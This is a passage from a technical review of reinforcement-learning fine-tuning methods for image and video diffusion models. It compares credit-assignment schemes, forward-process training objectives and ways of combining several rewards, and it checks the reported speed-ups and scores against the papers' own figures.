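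*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) combines the tree with a window of three consecutive steps. Every branch splits in three at each step in the window, which produces 27 pictures, and all the other steps use the ODE. The window's position is random, with early positions more likely. TreeGRPO normalises the final rewards once across the whole tree, then averages the resulting advantages back toward the root.

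Both methods weight these averages by each branch's probability under the generator. This counts the probability twice, because the sampler already draws likely branches more often, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version is not strictly unbiased. Each step draws tens of thousands of random numbers, so the probabilities of two branches usually differ by an enormous factor. The formula as written therefore gives nearly all the weight to one branch, unless the implementation averages log-probabilities over the entries of the image. Weighting made little difference to BranchGRPO's final HPS-v2.1 score, which was 0.363 with weighting and 0.361 with a plain average.

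### Better credit or cheaper sampling?

The main advantage claimed for these methods is that they save training time relative to DanceGRPO. The table gives the time per iteration and the HPS-v2.1 score, with DanceGRPO's value first and the new method's second. The TreeGRPO results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the others for FLUX, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 |
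|---|---|---|
| MixGRPO | 291 → 149 | 0.356 → 0.369 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 291 → 83 | 0.356 → 0.357 |
| BranchGRPO | 698 → 493 | 0.360 → 0.363 |
| BranchGRPO, some steps left out of the update | 698 → 314 | 0.360 → 0.369 |
| TreeGRPO | 174 → 72 | 0.356 → 0.374 |

The claimed 71% reduction in training time comes from MixGRPO-Flash, a faster version of MixGRPO that finishes the pictures with DPM-Solver++, an ODE solver that needs fewer steps. The figure applies only when the window stays at the start of denoising. With a moving window, an iteration takes 112 seconds, a reduction of 61%. About two thirds of the 71% reduction comes from training on four steps instead of 14, and DanceGRPO saves that same amount when it trains on four steps. The faster solver accounts for the rest of MixGRPO-Flash's reduction.

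The MixGRPO experiments also provide the best test of whether confining the noise improves results for the same compute. Li and colleagues trained DanceGRPO on only the first four steps while leaving noise in all 25, and it scored 0.333 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.235 on ImageReward. MixGRPO with its window fixed on the first four steps scored 0.354 and 1.580. Both methods trained on the same steps, but only DanceGRPO had noise in the other 21. Better credit assignment probably explains most of the difference, although ODE steps also produce cleaner images, which the reward model may score more accurately.

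Moving the window raised the HPS-v2.1 score further, to 0.367, and a less noisy SDE sampler raised it to 0.369. When HPS-v2.1 was the only training reward, MixGRPO also scored higher than DanceGRPO on the held-out ImageReward (1.396 against 1.141). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its lead over Flow-GRPO was smaller (0.342 against 0.331 on HPS-v2.1).

Li and colleagues claim that BranchGRPO improves alignment by up to 16% over DanceGRPO and cuts training time by nearly 55%. In their results, BranchGRPO scores 0.369 and DanceGRPO 0.360, an improvement of 2.5%. Another BranchGRPO score, 0.363, is 16% above untrained FLUX's 0.313, so the claimed 16% is probably a comparison with the untrained model. DanceGRPO improves on the untrained model by 15%.

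Sharing steps accounts for only 29 of the 55 percentage points of time that BranchGRPO saves. The rest comes from leaving some steps out of the update, which DanceGRPO can also do. In its usual setting, which trains on a random 60% of steps, DanceGRPO took 469 seconds per iteration and scored 0.353. Compared with that setting, BranchGRPO takes 33% less time when it leaves steps out and slightly more when it trains on all of them.

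There is also little sign that BranchGRPO's credit assignment improves the pictures. Without skipped steps, it scored slightly below DanceGRPO on three of the four scores: PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Skipping steps gave the best results on all four.

TreeGRPO's claim of training 2.4 times faster refers to time per iteration, not time to reach a given reward. TreeGRPO is about twice as fast as MixGRPO. Ding and Ye trained on HPS-v2.1, and TreeGRPO beat DanceGRPO on that score and on aesthetics but did worse on ImageReward (1.329 against 1.367) and the CLIP score (0.370 against 0.377).

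Part of TreeGRPO's advantage seems to come from the number of pictures it can generate. A tree with eight pictures scored 0.327 on HPS-v2.1, below DanceGRPO, while one with 64 scored 0.382. The shape of the tree also matters. A single tree with four splits scored 0.354, while two trees with three splits each scored 0.338, although both setups produced 16 pictures in about 60 seconds. The deeper tree had one more random step to learn from, so this comparison doesn't isolate credit assignment either.

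### Training on fewer steps or larger units

AdaScope saves computation by training only on the middle of the trajectory. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that early steps are too far from the final reward to learn from it, and that training on late steps encourages reward hacking because those steps only refine details. AdaScope scores the predicted clean image at each step, starts training when changes in the CLIP score settle down, and stops when changes in the reward settle down. All the steps in between still receive the same final reward.

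Most of the other evidence supports skipping late steps but not early ones. The first steps produced the largest differences in reward when TempFlow-GRPO made one step random at a time, and MixGRPO did well even when it trained only on those steps. AdaScope's starting rule also depends on reward models' scores for blurry predictions, and those scores are unreliable. The size of the saving is unclear too. Yan and colleagues' abstract says the cost fell by 59%, but their introduction says it fell to 59%, which would be a saving of only 41%.

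Another approach is to treat several consecutive steps as one action. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, divide each trajectory into chunks, grouping steps according to how the speed of change in the image rises and falls. If chunk $C_j$ contains $|C_j|$ steps with importance ratios $\rho_{i,n}$, its own ratio is their geometric mean, and its contribution to the objective is

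$$\rho_{i,j} = \Big(\prod_{n\in C_j}\rho_{i,n}\Big)^{1/|C_j|}, \qquad L_{i,j} = \min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,A_i\big),$$

apart from the KL penalty. The advantage $A_i$ is the usual group-relative one, computed from the final reward, and it is the same for every chunk.

The motivation is that uniform credit often rewards the wrong steps. Luo and colleagues scored noisy states with a separate model and found that 37% of the better steps belonged to trajectories with a worse final picture, and 44% of the worse steps to trajectories with a better one. They describe this as about half of all steps. But such mismatches average out over many samples, and chunks don't remove them. In the first update from a fresh batch, all ratios equal 1, so the gradient of a chunk's ratio is the average of its steps' log-probability gradients. If all chunks are the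 same size and the update uses all of them, the overall gradient is identical to GRPO's.

Any benefit must therefore come from unequal chunk sizes changing how much each step counts, from the choice of chunks to train on, or from clipping in later updates. For instance, a step with an extreme ratio no longer reaches the clipping limit if the other steps in its chunk offset it. When Luo and colleagues trained FLUX with a CLIP reward, the chunk method scored 0.69 on GenEval, compared with 0.67 for both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO and 0.66 for the original model. On DPG, a benchmark with long, detailed prompts, it scored 86.6, compared with 85.2 for DanceGRPO and 85.1 for Flow-GRPO. Adding an optional rule that trains more often on chunks where the image changes quickly lowered the chunk method's scores to 0.67 on GenEval and 85.1 on DPG.

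## Can training do without step-level credit?

DDPO, GRPO and their refinements treat each denoising step as an action, which creates the credit problem. The policy gradient multiplies an image's advantage by the noise the sampler drew at each step, although any one draw accounts for only part of the reward. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the inefficiency of methods like Flow-GRPO to this mismatch. A training method that never used those draws would not need to determine which of them mattered.

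Forward-process training does without step-level credit. It takes a finished image, adds fresh noise as in pretraining, and weights the ordinary denoising loss by the image's advantage. Reward-weighted regression, which did worse than DDPO and Flow-GRPO in earlier tests, is similar, but it only trains the network to imitate images, with more weight on high-reward ones. The newer forward-process methods also push the network away from low-reward images.

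### Pulling toward good pictures and pushing away from bad ones

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use a loss with one part for each purpose. (MARBLE, a later method for balancing conflicting rewards, builds on it.) A training round goes as follows:

1. Generate a group of pictures for each prompt with any sampler, and keep only the finished pictures.
2. Turn each reward into an advantage $A$ between −1 and 1 by subtracting the group mean, dividing by a normalising factor and clipping. Set $r = (1+A)/2$.
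3. Mix each picture with fresh noise at a random time. The true velocity of the mixture is $v = \epsilon - x_0$.
4. Update the network with the loss below.
5. Move the network used for sampling part of the way toward the updated one.

With $v_{\text{old}}$ for the velocity that the sampling network predicts and $b$ for a constant that sets the strength of the update, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r\,\|v_\theta^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-} - v\|^2 \Big], \qquad v_\theta^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm b\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}).$$

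A high-reward picture counts mostly in the first term, which pulls the network's prediction toward that picture's velocity. A low-reward picture counts mostly in the second, where the network's change has the opposite sign, so the same squared error pushes the prediction away. Multiplying out turns the two terms into one regression:

$$\mathcal{L} = b^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| v_\theta - \Big[v_{\text{old}} + \frac{A}{b}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})\Big] \Big\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

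The pixel used earlier has a true velocity of −1.2. Suppose the old network predicts −1.0 and $b = 1$. The target is −1.12 if the picture has an advantage of 0.6, and −0.88 if the advantage is −0.6.

A noisy state could have come from many pictures, and the network learns the average of their targets. If the old network is accurate, the average change is proportional to the covariance of advantage and velocity at that state, so the prediction shifts toward the better pictures where the possible pictures differ in reward. Late in denoising, the state almost determines the picture, so the reward hardly varies and the expected change is close to zero. The loss therefore distributes credit over noise levels without using reward gains or branching. Updates from a few pictures are still noisy, because all noisy versions of a picture get the same advantage.

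Training is sensitive to design choices, however. Rewards collapsed almost at once when Zheng and colleagues stopped pushing the model away from bad pictures. They also collapsed when the loss put more weight on low noise levels, so forward-process training still needs sensible weights across noise levels. When the sampling network copied the trained one after every round, training was fast at first and then collapsed.

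Wan and colleagues trace the instability to the assumption that the old network is accurate. Suppose its prediction at some state differs by $\delta$ from the average velocity of its own pictures after noising. The expected change is then proportional to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, v) + \bar{A}\,\delta,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage at that state. The second term does nothing to improve the reward. Advantages average to about zero over a group but not at each state, so this term only partly cancels. Updating the sampling network slowly helps because the loss then pulls the trained network back toward $v_{\text{old}}$. When Wan and colleagues kept the slow sampling network but removed that pull, training still collapsed.

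DiffusionART computes one direction per prompt, the covariance between the rewards and the finished images in a group. It then shifts the predicted velocity along this direction at the states the sampler visited, so it distinguishes even less between denoising steps. On HunyuanVideo, with visual and motion quality as rewards, it reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward in about a twelfth of the GPU time. The comparison uses the training rewards, so it is little evidence of whether the videos are better.

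### Weighting the pretraining loss

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, multiply the pretraining loss directly by the advantage and add a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\;\omega(t)\Big[ A_i\,\|v_\theta - (\epsilon - x_0^i)\|^2 + \beta\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \Big].$$

The weight $\omega(t)$ depends on the noise level. With the same advantages and weights, the first update from a fresh batch has the same gradient as DiffusionNFT's, up to a constant factor. The methods differ in what limits later updates. For a picture with a negative advantage, the first term here keeps falling as the network moves away from that picture, so the KL penalty, measured from a slowly updated copy of the network, has to limit the movement. DiffusionNFT's loss has a minimum whatever the sign of the advantage.

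The paper also explains why the policy gradient might learn more slowly. It shows that the policy gradient implicitly trains the network on a target computed from the next noisy state, whereas forward-process training uses the clean picture. Both targets are right on average, but the one computed from the noisy state varies more, and its variance grows as the denoising steps get shorter. At $t = 0.5$, the target for the score (the gradient of the log-density) has a variance per entry of 4 when computed from the clean picture, 7.2 when computed from the state at $t = 0.4$, and 27 when computed from the state at $t = 0.48$.

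Xue, Ge and colleagues confirmed on two datasets of small images that noisy targets slow pretraining. The result is less certain for reinforcement learning, because the variances describe the target before it is multiplied by an advantage. The proof also assumes a sampler with about twice the noise of Flow-GRPO's, so the equivalence isn't exact for Flow-GRPO.

### How large is the speed-up?

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trains 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO, depending on the reward. For Advantage Weighted Matching, the reported speedups on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are 17 times on GenEval, 19 times on text rendering and 35 times on PickScore. On FLUX, they are 8.5 times on text rendering and 6.8 times on PickScore.

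DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. However, the 0.24 was measured without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before fine-tuning, so guidance alone would have provided about half of the gain. The training is still useful because guidance runs the network twice at every step, with and without the prompt, and the trained model no longer needs it.

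The speed-ups also depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that their method reached 0.95 on GenEval 4.6 times as fast as Flow-GRPO and twice as fast as DiffusionNFT. That makes DiffusionNFT only about 2.3 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. They list a GenEval score of 0.89 for Advantage Weighted Matching, compared with 0.985 in its developers' tests. The 35-fold speed-up on PickScore was measured against a Flow-GRPO run that ended at 23.01, but Flow-GRPO reached 24.02 when Tong and colleagues reran it, close to Advantage Weighted Matching's best score of 24.03.

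To find out where the speed comes from, Choi and colleagues varied the training objective, the sampler and the way of estimating a picture's likelihood. One estimate adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps, as Flow-GRPO does. The other uses the denoising loss on the finished picture, which is related to the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the picture's likelihood. They conclude that the likelihood estimate matters most. With the ELBO and ODE sampling, four different objectives all scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on GenEval.

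Their measurements suggest that much of the speedup comes from the sampler. The ELBO made training only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with SDE sampling, but 4.68 times as fast with ODE sampling. It needed fewer prompts with either sampler, but SDE sampling took about 40 steps to produce usable pictures, compared with 10 for the ODE. The policy gradient can't use a pure ODE, so the ELBO also contributes to the sampler's speedup by making the faster sampler possible.

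The improvement probably doesn't come from estimating the likelihood more accurately. Training went badly with $(1-t)/t$, the weight that makes the denoising loss a bound on the likelihood, and well with simpler weights. Xue, Ge and colleagues also got better results with simpler weights.

The study compares forward-process training only with policy gradients that use uniform credit, so it doesn't test it against better step-level credit. The closest comparison is on GenEval, where Xue, Ge and colleagues list TempFlow-GRPO as 2.8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO and their own method as 17 times as fast.

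### Differentiating the reward through the sampler

With a differentiable reward, the chain rule can assign the credit. An ODE step of length $h_n$ sets $x_{t_{n+1}} = x_{t_n} - h_n v_\theta(x_{t_n})$, so the gradient of a finished picture's reward is

$$\nabla_\theta r = -\sum_{n} h_n \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_{t_n})}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_{t_{n+1}}} r .$$

The last factor describes how a small change in any entry of the state after step $n$ would affect the final reward. Backpropagation computes it one denoising step at a time, working backwards from the finished image, so each step and each region of the image gets its own credit. In the earlier example of a two-step generator, one sample gives the exact gradient for both means, while uniform credit needed thousands of samples.

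Backpropagating the reward through the sampling trajectory takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every network evaluation. The gradient can also explode, because each step multiplies it by another matrix of derivatives. According to Zheng and colleagues, these two problems restrict such methods to training the low-noise steps, which come after most of the composition is fixed. The methods also can't use the GenEval and text-rendering rewards, which aren't differentiable. ReFL, which scored only slightly below DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1, is one of these methods.

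### Credit for regions of the image

Defenders of finer credit can answer that Flow-GRPO was too coarse in space as well as in time. If a picture has a well-drawn wolf in front of a muddled sky, both get the same advantage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, keep the policy gradient but assign credit to image regions. Many recent generators divide the encoded picture into patches, called tokens. SGA-Flow-GRPO computes a separate importance ratio for each token at each denoising step and multiplies the picture's advantage by a credit between 0 and 1:

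$$S = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{G - \operatorname{median}(G)}{\tau\,\operatorname{MAD}(G)}\right).$$

$G$ is the size of the reward's gradient at a position in the finished picture, MAD is the median distance from the median, and $\tau$ controls the contrast. Regions with a large gradient get little credit, although the chain rule would give them the largest updates. Yang and colleagues reverse the order because they observed that large gradients often fall on regions irrelevant to the prompt.

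At their preferred setting, $\tau = 0.1$, the map is close to a mask that switches parts of the picture on and off, although they describe it as smooth. A position one MAD above the median gets a credit of 0.00005, and one the same distance below gets 0.99995. By definition, at least half of all positions are at least one MAD from the median, so their credits are at least this close to 0 or 1.

The test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GenEval, with the same group size for all methods. GenEval has no gradient, so the credit map came from PickScore and ImageReward instead.

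| Method | Training steps | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,000 | 0.94 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | 1,800 | 0.95 |

In these results, SGA-Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT converge at about the same speed, as the paper's abstract states, although the paper claims elsewhere that SGA-Flow-GRPO is faster. The DiffusionNFT figures match those Zheng and colleagues reported for training on five rewards. When they trained on GenEval alone, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 steps.

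Most of the speed-up over Flow-GRPO came from the separate ratios for each token, while the credit map mainly raised the final score. Like ratios for equal chunks of steps, token ratios don't change the direction of the first update from a fresh batch. They can help only by changing the size of the update or through clipping, which now stops updates from single tokens instead of the whole picture, and neither effect is a form of spatial credit.

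ViPO, the method in *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025), gives more credit to visually salient regions. It runs each finished image through DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and extracts the three main directions in which the network's features vary across the image. It uses these to build a map of important regions, then multiplies the advantage by that map. The map doesn't depend on the reward, so a region that tends to attract attention can get more credit even if it contributed little to the score.

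Training FLUX with HPS-v2.1 as the reward raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.312 to 0.332 with ViPO and to 0.320 with DanceGRPO. ViPO also raised the held-out ImageReward score from 1.15 to 1.19, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 1.04. The video model Wan2.1 scored 81.7 on the VBench benchmark after training with ViPO, 80.8 after training with DanceGRPO, and 80.9 without either.

In these experiments, separate ratios with equal credit everywhere lowered HPS-v2.1 to 0.304, below the untrained model. The results also varied erratically with the amount of smoothing applied to the map: 0.333 with none, 0.306 with light smoothing and 0.332 with moderate smoothing. Differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the improvement that Ni and colleagues attribute to salience.

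### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

MixGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO would be better baselines for forward-process training than Flow-GRPO with uniform credit, because they assign credit more precisely and already use the ODE for most steps. All methods should start from the same model, use the same guidance setting, prompts and rewards, and score the same number of images. The comparison should count all GPU time, including extra completions and credit maps, and each method's KL penalty or sampling network should be tuned with equal effort. Held-out metrics at equal distance from the original model would show whether the faster method is learning more or just drifting further, and several runs per method would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

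## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

Video scorers rate qualities such as frame sharpness, motion and match to the prompt separately, because a video can do well on one and badly on another. Training still needs one advantage per video, so developers have to decide how to combine the ratings.

### Three scores for one video

DanceGRPO's video rewards came from VideoAlign, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. To build it, they collected 16,000 prompts and used 12 video generators to make 108,000 videos. They arranged these into 182,000 examples, each with one prompt and two videos from different generators. Hired annotators compared the two videos on visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text, and could call a tie on any of the three.

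The scorer itself is a small model that reads video and text, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one output for each quality. Training pushes the score of the preferred video above that of the other. If two videos score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model assumes that an annotator prefers video A with probability

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}, \qquad \theta = 5,$$

and likewise for B, with the rest of the probability going to a tie. Two videos with equal scores tie two times out of three, and a win becomes likelier than a tie only when the scores differ by more than about 1.5. When Liu and colleagues left ties out of the model, it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called equal. GRPO would magnify such differences.

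In the network's sequence, the video comes first, then the outputs for visual and motion quality, and then the prompt, so the prompt can't influence those outputs. If it could, the same video could get a different visual score under a different prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the scorer on 26,500 further pairs that annotators had judged. VisionReward, a competing scorer, came second overall.

| Agreement with annotators | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text agreement |
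|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign, ties left out | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| VisionReward, ties left out | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoAlign, ties included | 59.7% | 66.0% | 53.8% |
| Random scores, ties included | 47.4% | 59.1% | 37.3% |

Random scores do so well in the last row because the test uses the most favourable threshold for calling a tie, and annotators evidently called many ties on motion. VideoAlign's motion score is only seven points better than random. Scoring videos for GRPO may also be harder than this test. GRPO compares videos that one generator made for one prompt, and these are usually more alike than the videos VideoAlign was trained on, which came from different generators.

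Visual quality, motion quality and text agreement compete when their rewards are combined. Liu and colleagues steered a video generator during sampling with the gradient of a weighted sum of the three scores, and used VideoAlign to compare the results with unsteered videos. With all the weight on text agreement, the steered videos won 70% of comparisons on text and 46% on motion. With the weight split between visual and motion quality, they won 93% on motion but only 27% on text. Weights of 0.1 for visual quality, 0.1 for motion and 0.8 for text gave win rates of 67%, 64% and 61%, respectively. Small weights on visual and motion quality were therefore enough to raise the motion win rate from 46% to 64%, so the weights are a poor predictor of how much each quality improves.

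### Adding scores or adding advantages

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. If sample $i$ gets the score $r_{k,i}$ from reward model $k$, then

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i},$$

and GRPO normalises these sums like any single reward.

*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) applies this to VideoAlign's three scores, with fixed weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor.

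Per-reward normalisation, as in MixGRPO, reverses the order by normalising each reward within the group before adding the resulting advantages, here multiplied by the weights $w_k$.

The two can disagree about which sample is best. Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign, and four images get the following scores from HPS (the learned preference model) and OCR (which checks the lettering). Both weights are 1.

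| Image | HPS | OCR | Normalised sum | Sum of normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.3 | −1.41 | −0.07 |

In the normalised sum, the OCR score determines which image ranks first. The first image wins by a wide margin although its HPS score is the lowest of the four. The average levels of the two scores have no effect, since GRPO subtracts the group mean. A score's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, and the standard deviation of OCR here is 6.3 times that of HPS. With separate normalisation, both scores count equally. The third image then wins because it is above average on HPS and average on OCR, while the first and last images are each very good on one score and very bad on the other.

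Multiplying HPS by 6.3 before adding would also have made the third image win. Per-reward normalisation is in effect a weighted sum with weights $w_k/\operatorname{std}_j r_{k,j}$, recalculated for every prompt. A fixed weight of 6.3 would be too large for a prompt where all four signs are nearly correct, because OCR varies less there.

The order also changes the strength of the update. A normalised sum always has a standard deviation of 1. When two equally weighted rewards are normalised separately, the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards within the group. In the example $\rho$ is −0.95, so the advantages nearly cancel and their standard deviation is 0.32. If both scores had ranked the images identically and with the same spacing, it would have been 2. Prompts on which the rewards agree therefore have more influence on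 the network. (Matching the scales doesn't resolve the conflict when two rewards pull the network's parameters in opposite directions.)

### What a normalised sum hides

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, make the case for separate normalisation in language models. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question, and each answer can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. In one case the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another case the second answer earns both rewards, and the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises both pairs of totals to −1 and 1, and an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than an answer that meets one. Separate normalisation gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. (The paper's own figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because it divides by $n-1$ in the standard deviation.)

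Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and take a higher count to mean a more informative signal. This is weak evidence, because adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count. Their method, GDPO, also misses a distinction that they say it preserves. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. They say GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and sum to zero.

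Learned image scores are continuous, so they seldom produce exact ties, but adding them still loses information about how much each score varies. When HPS and OCR are summed, an increase of 0.04 in either score earns the same credit, even though it is 1.8 standard deviations for HPS (the distance from the second image to the fourth) and a trivial 0.28 for OCR.

After adding up the advantages, GDPO divides the totals by their standard deviation over the whole batch, a step that MixGRPO's formula lacks. This keeps the size of the update from growing with the number of rewards, while an answer that beats its rival on both rewards still counts for more than one that beats it on a single reward. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

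Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs of each method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it got the format right 80.7% and 76.3% of the time. A model twice that size averaged 40.9% and 39.2% accuracy. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which, like GDPO, distinguishes total rewards of 0 and 1 from total rewards of 0 and 2. With this version, the smaller model never learned the format.

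Their results on mathematics are more mixed. The models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Over three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest difference was on AIME, a competition for school students, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its answers while keeping its accuracy about the same.

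This is decent evidence for language models and indirect evidence for image generators. *APE* (2026) applies GDPO to image generation, but it trains a prompt-rewriting model rather than the generator.

### When a reward hardly varies

Separate normalisation has a serious drawback because it scales every reward to the same spread, even one whose differences between a prompt's images are only noise. Suppose the OCR scores are again 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, but HPS now gives 0.290 to the first three images and 0.291 to the last. A difference of 0.001 is well within the error of a learned scorer, but separate normalisation turns the HPS scores into −0.58 for each of the first three images and 1.73 for the last. The combined advantages are 0.84, −0.58, −0.58 and 0.32, so the update reinforces the image with the worst lettering. With the plain sum, that image's advantage would have been −1.41.

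The same magnification makes single-reward GRPO unreliable when scores hardly differ, but with several rewards it also corrupts the signal from a useful one. The problem probably gets worse as training goes on, because a reward varies little between samples once the model reliably scores well on it.

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a remedy, which is to divide all the advantages for each reward by the largest standard deviation that reward has within any group in the batch. If another prompt in the batch had the largest HPS standard deviation, 0.022 as in the first example, the stray 0.001 would add about 0.03 to the advantage, and the combined advantages would be 1.40, −0.01, −0.01 and −1.38.

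Every prompt in the batch now has the same divisor, so this is again a weighted sum, with weights that adjust to the scale of each reward. Some of the benefit of separate normalisation is lost, because a reward that varies little for a given prompt counts for little there, even if its small differences are real. Because the divisor depends on the largest value in the batch, a single prompt with widely varying scores also reduces that reward's influence on all the other prompts. This is likely to happen in LongCat-Video, whose groups contain only four videos. Dividing by a standard deviation over the whole batch, as Sun and colleagues do with a single reward, would be steadier.

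### What video developers use

LongCat-Video's report gives its reward mix in full. It has four rewards, all with a weight of 1:

| Reward | Scorer | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3, with "A high-quality image" as the prompt | the average over all frames |
| Visual quality and text agreement | HPSv3, with the video's caption as the prompt | the best-scoring 30% of frames |
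| Motion quality | VideoAlign, further trained on Meituan's own data | the video in shades of grey |
| Text agreement | VideoAlign, further trained on Meituan's own data | the video in colour |

HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPS scorers used for images. The second variant of HPSv3 in the table leaves out most frames because a caption may describe something visible for only part of the video. The motion scorer is given video without colour because it previously gave higher scores to certain colours, which have nothing to do with motion.

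Even when the rewards have equal weights, some qualities count more than others. HPSv3 supplies two of the four rewards, and two reflect agreement with the text, but only one reflects motion. The motion reward is important because HPSv3 alone pushes the generator toward videos that barely move. All four rewards rose during training, so the mix is workable, though another might be better.

NVIDIA used VideoAlign's three scores to fine-tune Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model for robotics and similar uses. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports each score and their sum before and after training. It also reports that human voters on average preferred the fine-tuned model's videos, which is better evidence because the votes played no part in the training. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) credits its use of several reward models with more natural motion, more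 coherent structure and higher visual fidelity. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes Seedance's training as maximising these rewards directly.

### One reward after another

Developers can avoid having to match the rewards' scales by training on one reward at a time. Each update then normalises a single reward, so OCR can't outweigh HPS. However, a later stage may undo an earlier one, because its reward doesn't preserve what the model has already learned. In DanceGRPO's tests, training on HPS-v2.1 alone lowered FLUX's GenEval score, so a stage like that could undo much of the gains from an earlier stage on object composition. A KL penalty that holds the model near its state at the end of the previous stage should reduce the damage, but it also slows progress on the new reward.

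Switching rewards at every update leaves less time for forgetting. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest trained this way, with separate prompts for each reward. If all rewards share the same prompts and each update picks reward $k$ with probability $w_k$, the updates are on average the same as those from per-reward normalisation with weights $w_k$, but noisier.

*Video Generation Models* describes a method called self-paced GRPO, which gradually shifts emphasis during training from visual quality to temporal coherence and agreement with the prompt. The survey says that this keeps rewards from saturating (reaching a level where the samples all score about the same) and makes long training runs more stable.

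Even when a model trains on all rewards together, it may learn them one after another. In the NVIDIA experiments on mathematics, both GRPO and GDPO brought nearly all answers under the length limit within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, but reducing it to 0.25 clearly did. The weight had to be this low because writing less is much easier than solving the problem.

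Liu and colleagues got better results by making the easy reward depend on the hard one, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. An image developer could likewise give the aesthetic reward only to images with correctly spelled signs, but a group with no such images would then provide no aesthetic signal.

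### Shifting weight away from saturated rewards

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, try to adjust the weights automatically. They argue that fixed weights cause two problems in video training. The generator can raise one score at the expense of the others, and rewards that have saturated keep adding noise to the sum. Their method, TaRoS, puts the rewards in order, with visual quality first, because people can't judge motion or content well in a blurry video. For each prompt, it then computes a utility $g_k$ for each reward and turns the utilities into weights:

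$$g_k = h(\bar r_k - \tau_k) + \beta\,\big[S(r_k) - S(r_{k+1})\big], \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_l e^{g_l}} .$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the group's average score, $\tau_k$ is a threshold, and $h$ is a smooth function that rises with its input, such as a sigmoid. $S$ measures how unevenly the score is spread over the group. It is 0 when all $G$ videos score the same and 1 when only one video scores anything:

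$$S(r_k) = \frac{\sqrt{G} - \|r_k\|_1/\|r_k\|_2}{\sqrt{G}-1} .$$

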